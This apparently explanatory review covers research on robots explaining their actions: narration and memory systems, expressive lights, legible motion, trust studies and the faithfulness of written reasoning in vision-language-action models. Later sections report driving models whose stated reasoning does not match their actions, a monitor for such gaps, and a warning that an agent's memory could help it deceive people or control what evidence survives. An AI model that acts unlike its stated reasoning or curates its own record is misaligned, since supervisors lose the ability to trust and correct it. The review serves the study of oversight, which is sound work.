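REFLECT was weaker on failures of low-level control. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *I Can Tell What I Am Doing*, added joint positions and the history of the robot's subgoals. Their system, RONAR, narrates as the robot works and has three modes. Alert mode mentions only what needs the user's attention, info mode gives a short account without numbers, and debug mode includes everything.

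The researchers recorded 70 runs of four household tasks, which included 76 failures. RONAR scored around 11% higher than REFLECT at explaining the failures, although REFLECT had to run without audio because the robot had no microphone. In a study with 24 people, participants rated RONAR's narrations 4.50 out of 5 overall on average, compared with 2.81 for REFLECT's. Participants also found and explained failures faster with the narrations than with raw video. Adding graphs of the sensor readings to the video did not make them more accurate.

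To keep up with the data, RONAR narrates only selected moments. At the setting the researchers used, it kept about 3% of frames. For 38% of the failures, none of these frames was within 1.5 seconds of the event, so the model has to infer the failure from its aftermath.

### Searching months of memory

REFLECT and RONAR deal with single tasks, but a household robot may have to answer questions about last month. Its whole history would be too long for a language model to process each time. Bärmann, DeChant and colleagues (2024), in *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience*, presented H-EMV, a system that organises the history as a tree. Raw recordings form the lowest level, followed by scenes, events and goals, and a language model writes increasingly general summaries above them. To answer a question, a model starts with the top summary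 and opens the branches that look relevant. If the text isn't enough, it can have a second model examine the stored images.

The longest test histories combined 100 simulated household episodes spanning almost two months. H-EMV answered 34% of the questions correctly and 62% at least partly correctly, using about 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Putting the entire history into one prompt took more than a million tokens for 50 episodes, and 100 episodes did not fit in the prompt.

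The group also recorded 3.3 hours of activity by ARMAR-7, a newer Karlsruhe humanoid, and wrote 30 questions about it. The best version of the system answered 43% of them correctly and 70% at least partly correctly. Bärmann and colleagues examined 20 faulty answers from another version and found that retrieval errors had contributed to 19 of them and faults in the tree to seven. In one retrieval error, the model was asked about the last time the robot grasped the milk but opened a branch of the tree about an earlier occasion.

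### Learning what to forget

H-EMV builds its tree from a finished recording and never deletes anything. *Learning to Forget* (Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues, April 2026) presents a successor, H²-EMV, which builds the tree while the robot works, forgets old entries and learns from its user what to keep.

When a new observation arrives, a language model receives the latest groups of entries and either adds the observation to one of them or starts a new group. If the latest group is "I opened the microwave, placed Potato_4 inside, closed it, and turned it on" and the robot then turns the microwave off, the model merges the two into "I cooked Potato_4 in the microwave". This change may affect the summary one level up, so the process repeats until a level stays the same. A separate algorithm keeps entries apart when there is a long time gap between them, because a language model might otherwise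 merge the robot's last position in the evening with the same position the next morning.

Each entry in the tree has an expiry time:

τ = *t*ₑₙ𝒹 + Δ*t* · γ

Here *t*ₑₙ𝒹 is the time the event ended and Δ*t* is the default lifetime at that level of the tree, such as 15 minutes for a raw observation and a day for a goal. The factor γ is 1 up to the level of goals and then doubles with each level, so general summaries last longer than details.

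When an entry expires, a language model reads it along with the summary above it and a numbered list of rules about what matters to the user. The model returns a relevance score α, and the system adds α · Δ*t* to the expiry time. Suppose the robot finished a goal at noon on Monday and the system checks the entry on Tuesday evening. A score of 0 deletes the entry, 3 keeps it until noon on Friday, and "inf" keeps it permanently. The model's instructions are to return 0 unless a rule justifies keeping the entry or the entry is particularly important. A deleted entry leaves a marker with its time span, so the robot can detect that information is missing.

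The rules come from conversations with users. In one, a user asked ARMAR-7 whom it had met, and it could recall only a human in the kitchen. The user replied "that would have been important", and a language model updated the rules. On a later occasion, the robot answered that it had met Leonard in the kitchen on the afternoon of 23 December 2025. The rules guide what the robot writes in its summaries as well as what it deletes.

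### The cost of forgetting

Bärmann and colleagues tested H²-EMV in two rounds. They asked the first question only after the relevant details had passed their default lifetime. A program then gave feedback of the form "You should always remember X", and the second question was about a later event of the same kind. The table shows the percentage of fully correct answers, the final number of entries at the level of goals and above, and the number of tokens used to answer questions.

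| Test and system | Round 1 | Round 2 | Entries | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5 simulated episodes** | | | | |
| H²-EMV | 20% | 34% | 52.2 | 9.4 |
| H²-EMV without forgetting or feedback | 48% | 28% | 131.8 | 9.1 |
| H-EMV | 58% | 44% | 94.9 | 14.6 |
| Plain list of goals, no forgetting | 54% | 58% | – | 9.8 |
| **25 simulated episodes** | | | | |
| H²-EMV | 14% | 20% | 265.1 | 10.2 |
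| H²-EMV without forgetting or feedback | 26% | 22% | 917.8 | 11.1 |
| H-EMV | 42% | 22% | 621.6 | 21.0 |
| Plain list of goals, no forgetting | 70% | 72% | – | 37.0 |
| **ARMAR-7 recordings** | | | | |
| H²-EMV | 12% | 20% | 231.8 | 13.9 |
| H²-EMV without forgetting or feedback | 36% | 22% | 459.6 | 9.7 |
| H-EMV | 32% | 44% | 259.2 | 18.6 |

The researchers' abstract reports a 45% smaller memory, 35% less compute per query and a 70% gain in accuracy in the second round. It gives these figures for the simulated tasks and 20.5 hours of ARMAR-7 recordings together, but they match the results of the five-episode simulation, where the memory and compute savings are relative to H-EMV. On the robot's own recordings, H²-EMV's memory was only 11% smaller than H-EMV's and its queries used 25% less compute. Fully correct answers rose from six to ten out of 50.

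Forgetting roughly halved first-round accuracy in simulation. Feedback raised H²-EMV's accuracy from 20% to 34%, a relative improvement of 70%, but H-EMV got 44% right in the same round. The feedback was also ideal, since it named exactly what the next question would be about. Even so, H²-EMV had already deleted the low-level details needed for 64% of the second-round questions in the shorter histories and 80% in the longer ones.

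The comparison with the plain list is the least favorable to H²-EMV. With five episodes, searching the list took about as much computation and gave far more correct answers. With 25, the list was still much more accurate, but querying it took 3.6 times as much computation. Bärmann and colleagues argue plausibly that this would become unmanageable over a robot's lifetime, but their tests stop well short of that point. These figures also exclude building the tree online and deciding what to forget, which make H²-EMV use more computation overall, though the robot can do much of that work at night.

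As with H-EMV, most of the remaining errors came from retrieval, with the model failing to find information that was in memory. In one confusing live conversation, ARMAR-7 told a user that it had not reached the fridge. Asked why not, it replied that it had never tried. When the user combined the two questions, it said that it had aborted the trip but that its history did not contain the reason. The system searches the memory afresh for each question, so its answers can be inconsistent.

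### What became of the 2016 parameters

Users of H-EMV and H²-EMV ask questions such as "When did you last move to the counter?" instead of choosing from a menu of settings, and the question determines most of what the original parameters specified.

| 2016 parameter | Zhu and colleagues, 2017 | RONAR, 2024 | H-EMV and H²-EMV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | Coordinates, landmarks or a rough direction | Depends on the mode | Depends on how far down the tree the model searches |
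| Locality | Filter by time and object | The latest selected moment | The time, place or object in the question |
| Specificity | Amount of detail about each movement | Depends on the mode | Depends on the question and the model's judgement |

Users no longer need a classifier to translate their requests into settings, which is a big improvement for them. However, the level of detail is less predictable, and the tests mostly don't measure it. Bärmann and colleagues counted a true answer as correct even if it was far too detailed. Under the 2016 scheme, a detailed narrative would have been the wrong account for an office worker who wanted a summary.

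H²-EMV's rules are preferences about what the robot should remember, so they have to exist before it deletes the relevant entries. A user who disliked a CoBot's account, by contrast, could ask for another one because the route data was still there.

### The citation record

The 2016 paper's influence is clearest in work from Karlsruhe. Zhu and colleagues wrote that they based their work on the 2016 verbalization concept, and they kept two of its three parameters. In 2024, the H-EMV team credited the 2016 paper with introducing the term "verbalizing" for robot experience, and in 2026 the H²-EMV team credited it with first proposing the task. Neither system uses the 2016 algorithm. The lower levels of H-EMV's tree follow REFLECT, which does not cite the 2016 paper.

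REFLECT does cite DeChant and Bauer, who called their 2022 paper the first to address, perform and evaluate robot action summarization directly. They did not cite the 2016 paper either, and DeChant and colleagues did not mention it in their 2023 discussion of related work. The 2016 system's Summary setting already produced short accounts of a robot's route, so the claim to be first holds only for a narrower task, such as learning to condense a series of varied actions. DeChant and Bauer later co-authored the H-EMV paper, which cites both lines of work.

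RONAR's three modes look like a simplified version of abstraction and specificity, and both reflect the idea that developers and ordinary users need different accounts. But Wang and colleagues don't link their modes to the 2016 paper, which they cite only as one of several earlier attempts limited to a specific domain or task setup.

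## What explanations do for human supervisors, and whether they are true

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Manuela Veloso*, a profile of the CoBot project, includes the prediction that the robots' explanations "will increase the understanding, and robot safety". Whether they do depends on their accuracy, faithfulness and usefulness for oversight, as well as their wording. Suppose a CoBot tells an office manager that it was late because a cart blocked the corridor. The explanation is accurate if a cart did block it. It is faithful if the cart caused the delay, rather than a long elevator wait that the explanation omits. It is useful for oversight if it helps the manager notice and correct a problem, for instance by having the carts moved.

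An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. The evaluations of REFLECT and H-EMV mostly measured accuracy. The PlanVerb survey showed that readers could find a stated reason, but it did not test whether they could catch a mistake in the plan.

### Lights for people who are too far away to ask

Speech and on-screen text reach only people near the robot. In *Enhancing Human Understanding of a Mobile Robot's State and Actions using Expressive Lights*, published the same year as the verbalization paper, Baraka, Rosenthal and Veloso (2016) tested a signal that works at a distance. They fitted a CoBot with a strip of 91 LEDs, and a program showed the robot's state as one of three animations. A green bar grew as the robot progressed through a task, fast red flashes meant something was blocking its path, and a slow blue pulse meant it was waiting for a person's help.

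Forty-two people watched nine videos of CoBot in ambiguous situations, filmed from a distance without speech or a readable screen. In one, the robot stood at an elevator while people walked past. In another, it waited for confirmation after someone took the coffee it had delivered. After each video, participants chose one of four explanations of what the robot was doing. Those who saw the robot's lights on were right 75.66% of the time, compared with 56.08% for those who saw the same scenes with the lights off. The benefit did not differ significantly between scenes, although the researchers had designed each light animation for only one scene.

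The lights had a weaker effect on trust. Participants who saw them disagreed more strongly with the statement that they would not trust robots as much as before (4.29 against 3.52 out of 5). The researchers interpreted this as an increase in trust, but participants whose trust hadn't changed could also disagree with the statement. The two groups reported similar levels of trust in CoBot itself.

In one video, CoBot swerves to avoid a person, ends up facing the branch of a plant, and stops because it treats the branch as an obstacle. Its lights flash red to signal that it is blocked. The flashes come from the same internal state that stopped the robot, so they are faithful even if a person would have brushed past the leaves. Someone who sees the signal can tell that the robot has mistaken a harmless plant for an obstacle, and can move the branch.

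CoBot had already run with its lights for more than a year, and the researchers had noticed people behaving differently around it but had not measured the change. Baraka and Veloso (2020) later found that lights could also improve how people worked with the robot.

### Movement that gives away the goal

A robot can also communicate through the way it moves. Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer can infer a robot's goal from its movement. Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa gave it a formula in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013):

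Legibility(ξ) = ∫ *P*(*G*\* | ξ₀→ₜ) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*, with *f*(*t*) = *T* − *t*

Here ξ is a movement that lasts time *T*, and *G*\* is the robot's actual goal. *P* is the probability an observer assigns to that goal after seeing the movement up to time *t*. The weight *f*(*t*) shrinks as the movement goes on, so an early correct guess counts for more than a late one. Their model of the observer assumes that people expect efficient movement and judge a goal likely if the path so far is a sensible way to start towards it.

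Suppose a robot hand reaches for one of two cups, and an observer guesses which one at 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds of a four-second reach. The guesses are weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the hand goes straight to the cup, the observer's probabilities for that cup might be 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, which gives a legibility of 0.56. If it swings out to the side away from the other cup, they might be 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, which gives 0.72. An article on Robohub makes the same point with a hand reaching for a green object. The direct reach is predictable, meaning that people expect it once they know the goal, but they can't tell from it which object is the goal.

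This work influenced Rosenthal's next project. She and Srinivasa co-chaired the committee for Li's 2017 master's thesis, *Automatically Evaluating and Generating Clear Robot Explanations*, which studied both words and movement. Li noted that the 2016 verbalization work explained a robot's decisions and experience but not its intentions. In the part on words, online participants wrote 1,400 sentences of instructions for picking out one block from a cluttered table, and other people then tried to find the block. The clearest instructions mentioned conspicuous visual features and specified whose left or right to use. Li then wrote algorithms to generate similar instructions.

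The part on movement used a robot that crosses a grid of dirt, grass and rock and prefers one terrain. People who see it detour have to work out why. Li identified two kinds of informative point along a path: inflection points, where the robot changes course because of the terrain, and compromise points, where it crosses terrain it would rather avoid. Observers were best at understanding the robot's preference and applying it to new maps when a path had many inflection points and few compromise points.

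*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) tested legible movement on people who had to get past the robot. Forty-five participants walked back and forth along a two-metre-wide hallway while a robot came towards them under each of five controllers. For each encounter, the researchers measured how long before the closest point the person and robot were reliably on course to pass at least 0.8 m apart. They also estimated the robot's share of the avoidance.

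| What the robot's movement signalled | Conflict resolved before closest point | Robot's share of avoidance | Competence rating (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passing side already emerging between the two | 1.63 s | 0.23 | 5.75 |
| A passing side chosen to suit the person | 1.16 s | 0.19 | 5.66 |
| A passing side fixed at random | 1.22 s | 0.18 | 5.05 |
| Nothing | 0.28 s | 0.14 | 5.05 |
| Its destination | 0.08 s | 0.09 | 4.62 |

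Signalling the destination, the usual choice in earlier work, did no better than signalling nothing. Pedestrians in a hallway can already see where the robot is going, but they need to know which side it will take. The controllers that adapted to the person also moved out of the way more, so people may have rated them partly on politeness. The random-side controller gives a cleaner comparison, because it often went against the side people normally choose and still resolved conflicts almost a second earlier than no signal.

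Another 45 people did the same task while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. Their ratings no longer differed between controllers, but their movements still did. Conflicts ended 2.35 seconds before the closest point with the best controller and 0.81 seconds before it with no signal. Legible movement therefore helped people who were hardly paying attention to the robot, and a spoken account is unlikely to do the same.

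Logistics workers in *But Where Are You Going*, a study of mobile robots in the workplace, likewise focused most on how the robots moved. Verbal explanations can also take time. Nayyar (2020) pointed out that an explanation might persuade people to follow a robot out of a building in an emergency but might also slow them down, which is why emergency staff learn to avoid conversation. However, lights and movements can't answer questions about what a robot did the day before. Expressive movement can also mislead, since a designer could use the same formula to make observers confident of the wrong goal.

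### What a short explanation did to people's attention

Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, gave 60 people two tasks at once. They played the video game Snake on a laptop and could not pause it. Beside them, a small robot called Cozmo drove across a map about a metre wide, and they had to press a button if it entered a certain type of square, such as a comet on a map of outer space. Each person monitored the robot on three maps, for about a minute each. The robot made no error on one map, an error near the start on another and an error near the end on the third, in random order.

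All participants heard what to report, and half also heard that the robot "is programmed to avoid the comets". Rosenthal and Carter used the game to measure trust, since people who keep playing well are probably not watching the robot much.

On the first two maps, people who had heard the explanation pressed more keys and lost the game less often. By the third map, the groups were about the same. The effect of the explanation differed significantly between maps (p = 0.045 for key presses and 0.014 for losses), but no comparison on a single map was significant and the explanation had no overall effect. It did not change how quickly people reported an error. In the questionnaires, errors lowered trust in the robot, but the explanation had no main effect.

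Rosenthal and Carter concluded that an explanation can counteract the novelty of an unfamiliar robot. The data fit that conclusion but don't firmly establish it. It is also hard to tell from the data whether the shift in attention was harmless, because the task was too easy for an explanation to make much difference. Participants knew exactly what kind of error to look for, no trial had more than one error, and both groups reported errors quickly and accurately.

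The explanation was also untrue. Cozmo followed fixed paths without sensing where it was, and in two of the three trials the researchers had chosen a path that entered the forbidden squares. Both groups already knew which squares mattered, so the explanation gave people little information about where to look and mainly added false reassurance.

In a later study, *The Impact of Route Descriptions on Human Expectations for Robot Navigation*, Rosenthal, Vichivanives and Carter tested descriptions with more information about the route. They gave participants one of several types of explanation of a robot's path, then measured how well people could predict the path, how they divided their attention between the robot and a dot-tracking task, and how predictable and trustworthy they found the robot. The type of explanation significantly affected people's predictions. Concise explanations that required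 no mental transformation were the most effective at reducing attention to the robot. A list of left and right turns presumably requires such a transformation, because the reader has to work out which way the robot is facing. Room and corridor names, as used in Level 4 of the 2016 system, presumably would not.

### When it is safe to look away

An office delivery robot is meant to free people's attention, so it is of little use if someone has to watch it for the whole trip. An explanation that stops people from watching a reliable new robot saves them time at little risk.

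An explanation changes how much people watch a robot, but not how often it makes mistakes. Watching less is therefore safe only if they were watching too much before, or if the explanation helps them decide when to look. A route description can help them decide, because someone who knows that the robot should be on the seventh-floor bridge by now can check with one glance. "It is programmed to avoid the comets" also gives a supervisor a standard to check against, but no better idea of when the robot might violate it. If errors are rare and serious, as with a car or a hospital robot, this kind of reassurance could leave a supervisor looking elsewhere when one happens.

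Neither of Rosenthal's experiments shows how large this danger is. The attention and prediction measures in the route study don't show whether people would notice if a robot left its described path. An experiment on oversight would need harder-to-spot errors and some wrong explanations, and would count the errors people missed.

Several researchers have aimed for accurate trust rather than more trust. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) developed a way for robots to generate explanations automatically, on the theory that people who understand a robot's decisions better will trust it more accurately. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a large evaluation in which explainability correlated with trust and performance. However, participants got feedback more promptly than supervisors at work usually do. They saw the correct answer and their running score after every question, so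 they could learn when the virtual agent's advice was bad.

### Why a fluent reason may not be the real one

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what produced the behaviour. A template filled from a plan can omit things, as the CoBot's accounts omitted waiting times, but it can hardly invent them. It can still be wrong if the log is wrong or if the program treats a side effect as a purpose. Even then, a developer can trace every phrase to an entry in the plan or the log. A language model can write a plausible reason that corresponds to nothing in the robot's records or decision-making.

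Language models produce such reasons in two ways. REFLECT's explanations come from a model that had no part in controlling the robot, so they are hypotheses that a person can compare with the recordings. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions directly into movement, can write out their reasoning before they act. This text looks like a transcript of the decision, but researchers have to test whether it is one.

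*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. Generating text might help a driving model drive better even if the text doesn't describe how it drives. In the paper's example, a fallen tree blocks the lane, and the model writes that the next lane is clear and that it may cross the dashed line. If these are its actual reasons, it should stay in its lane when there is no tree.

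In their strictest definition, each step of the reasoning depends only on the one before it, and the action depends only on the last. In simplified form, if *o* is what the model observes, *z* is the final written decision and *a* is the action, then replacing the decision with *z*′ should give

*p*(*a* | do(*z* = *z*′), *o*) = *p*(*a* | *z*′)

The "do" means that an experimenter overwrites the text. If "keep lane" is changed to "turn right", the car should turn right, and the image should have no separate influence on the action. Hardly any useful driving model could satisfy this completely, because "turn right" doesn't specify where the kerb is. A more realistic requirement is that changing the stated decision changes the action to match.

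### Tests on robot models

Researchers first developed such tests for language models. They altered the written reasoning or cut it short, then checked whether the answer changed. Only a few such tests exist so far for robot models, and most concern driving.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) compared driving models trained with different kinds of information. Planning scores dropped sharply without data on the car's own motion and its navigation instructions but barely changed without the written reasoning, which suggested that the reasoning was a byproduct. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) argues that this comparison tests whether reasoning helps in training, but not whether a given model's path depends on the text it has just written. Testing that requires changing the meaning of the text while keeping the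 model and the scene fixed.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) ran a test of this kind by inserting reasoning that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration into the same scene. The planned paths were nearly identical as long as the model could see the road or had the car's recent motion. Removing the reasoning also left the paths almost unchanged in both driving models tested. A supervisor who read "emergency braking" would have been misled about what the car was about to do.

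*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports that written reasoning did affect how a simulated robot arm acted. The arm was controlled by DeepThinkVLA, a model that exposes its reasoning as plain text. The researchers corrupted the robot's instruction, which made it fail more often, and then replaced its reasoning with the text it writes when the instruction is intact. This restored 47.8 percentage points of the success rate it had lost.

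The results are probably compatible. In the driving tests, the image and the car's recent motion already indicate where to go, so the model can ignore the text. The arm's tasks came from a set in which only the language specifies the goal, and the correct reasoning supplied information missing from the corrupted instruction. Written reasoning seems to affect a model's actions when it contains information the model can't get elsewhere. A human supervisor can correct such a robot by editing its text, but wrong text will mislead it just as effectively.

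Training can also improve a model's driving without improving its reasoning. Foutter and colleagues compared an Alpamayo driving model before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded better paths, using 200 samples. The later version often predicted paths more accurately even when a human annotator judged its reasoning equal or worse. The researchers then trained a critic called Pinocchio to check whether the scene description matches the image, whether each step follows from the last, and whether the path fits the stated reason. Using the critic's scores as a reward improved their measure of faithfulness by 4% over the leading alignment method and 18% over training on path error alone.

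Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass every consistency check without using its written reasoning to choose its action. Their test with edited images has a similar limitation. If the car stops changing lanes once the tree is removed from the image, the tree affected its decision, but the model may have reacted to the tree directly without using the text. A mismatch between words and movement is easier to interpret. *Do What You Say* (2025) focuses on this mismatch, defined as a gap between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions. A monitor that detects the gap can warn a supervisor that the robot isn't doing what it wrote, even if nobody knows why.

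### Memory as an aid to oversight and as a risk

The practical case for robot narration remains strong because nobody can read months of raw logs. The RONAR study suggests that a mostly accurate account can direct a supervisor to the right minute of video. The supervisor can then use the recording to establish what happened.

Chad DeChant, who had worked on robot summaries since 2022, weighed this benefit against the dangers in *Episodic Memory in AI Agents Poses Risks That Should Be Studied and Mitigated* (2025). An agent that remembers its actions is easier to question and monitor. But memory could also help it deceive people, let it retain information they don't want it to have, and make its behaviour harder to predict, since that behaviour would depend on a history no tester has seen. DeChant proposed four principles: people should be able to interpret an agent's memories, people should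 be able to add or delete them, the memories should be separable from the rest of the system, and the agent should not be able to edit them.

H²-EMV, which DeChant did not co-author, shows how hard it is to reconcile the last principle with a useful memory. Its forgetting is sensible for a household robot, but the robot's own software then determines what evidence will exist if something goes wrong.

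### A record that nobody has edited

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka had proposed a remedy in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). They argued that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal states so that investigators could find out how and why an accident happened. Unlike a narrator, the recorder does not have to wait for a question or select what is relevant to a listener.

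The transparency standard IEEE 7001 treats explanation and recording as separate needs. Winfield chaired the working group for the standard, which the engineering association IEEE approved in 2021. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. The higher levels for users resemble the verbalization programme. The system explains what it just did, then at the next level answers questions about what it would do in another situation, and at the top level gives continuous explanations adapted to the user. For investigators, the levels concern the recording of data. A robot could therefore reach a high level for users but only a low one for accident investigators.

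A recorder takes its data from the robot's sensors, so it won't show a cart that the sensors missed. Investigators may need an outside camera to show that the cart was there. A list of sensor readings and motor commands also doesn't explain why a neural network made the robot turn. But if investigators have the exact inputs and the same version of the model, they can rerun the decision with the cart removed from the image or the reasoning rewritten, and see whether the robot still turns.
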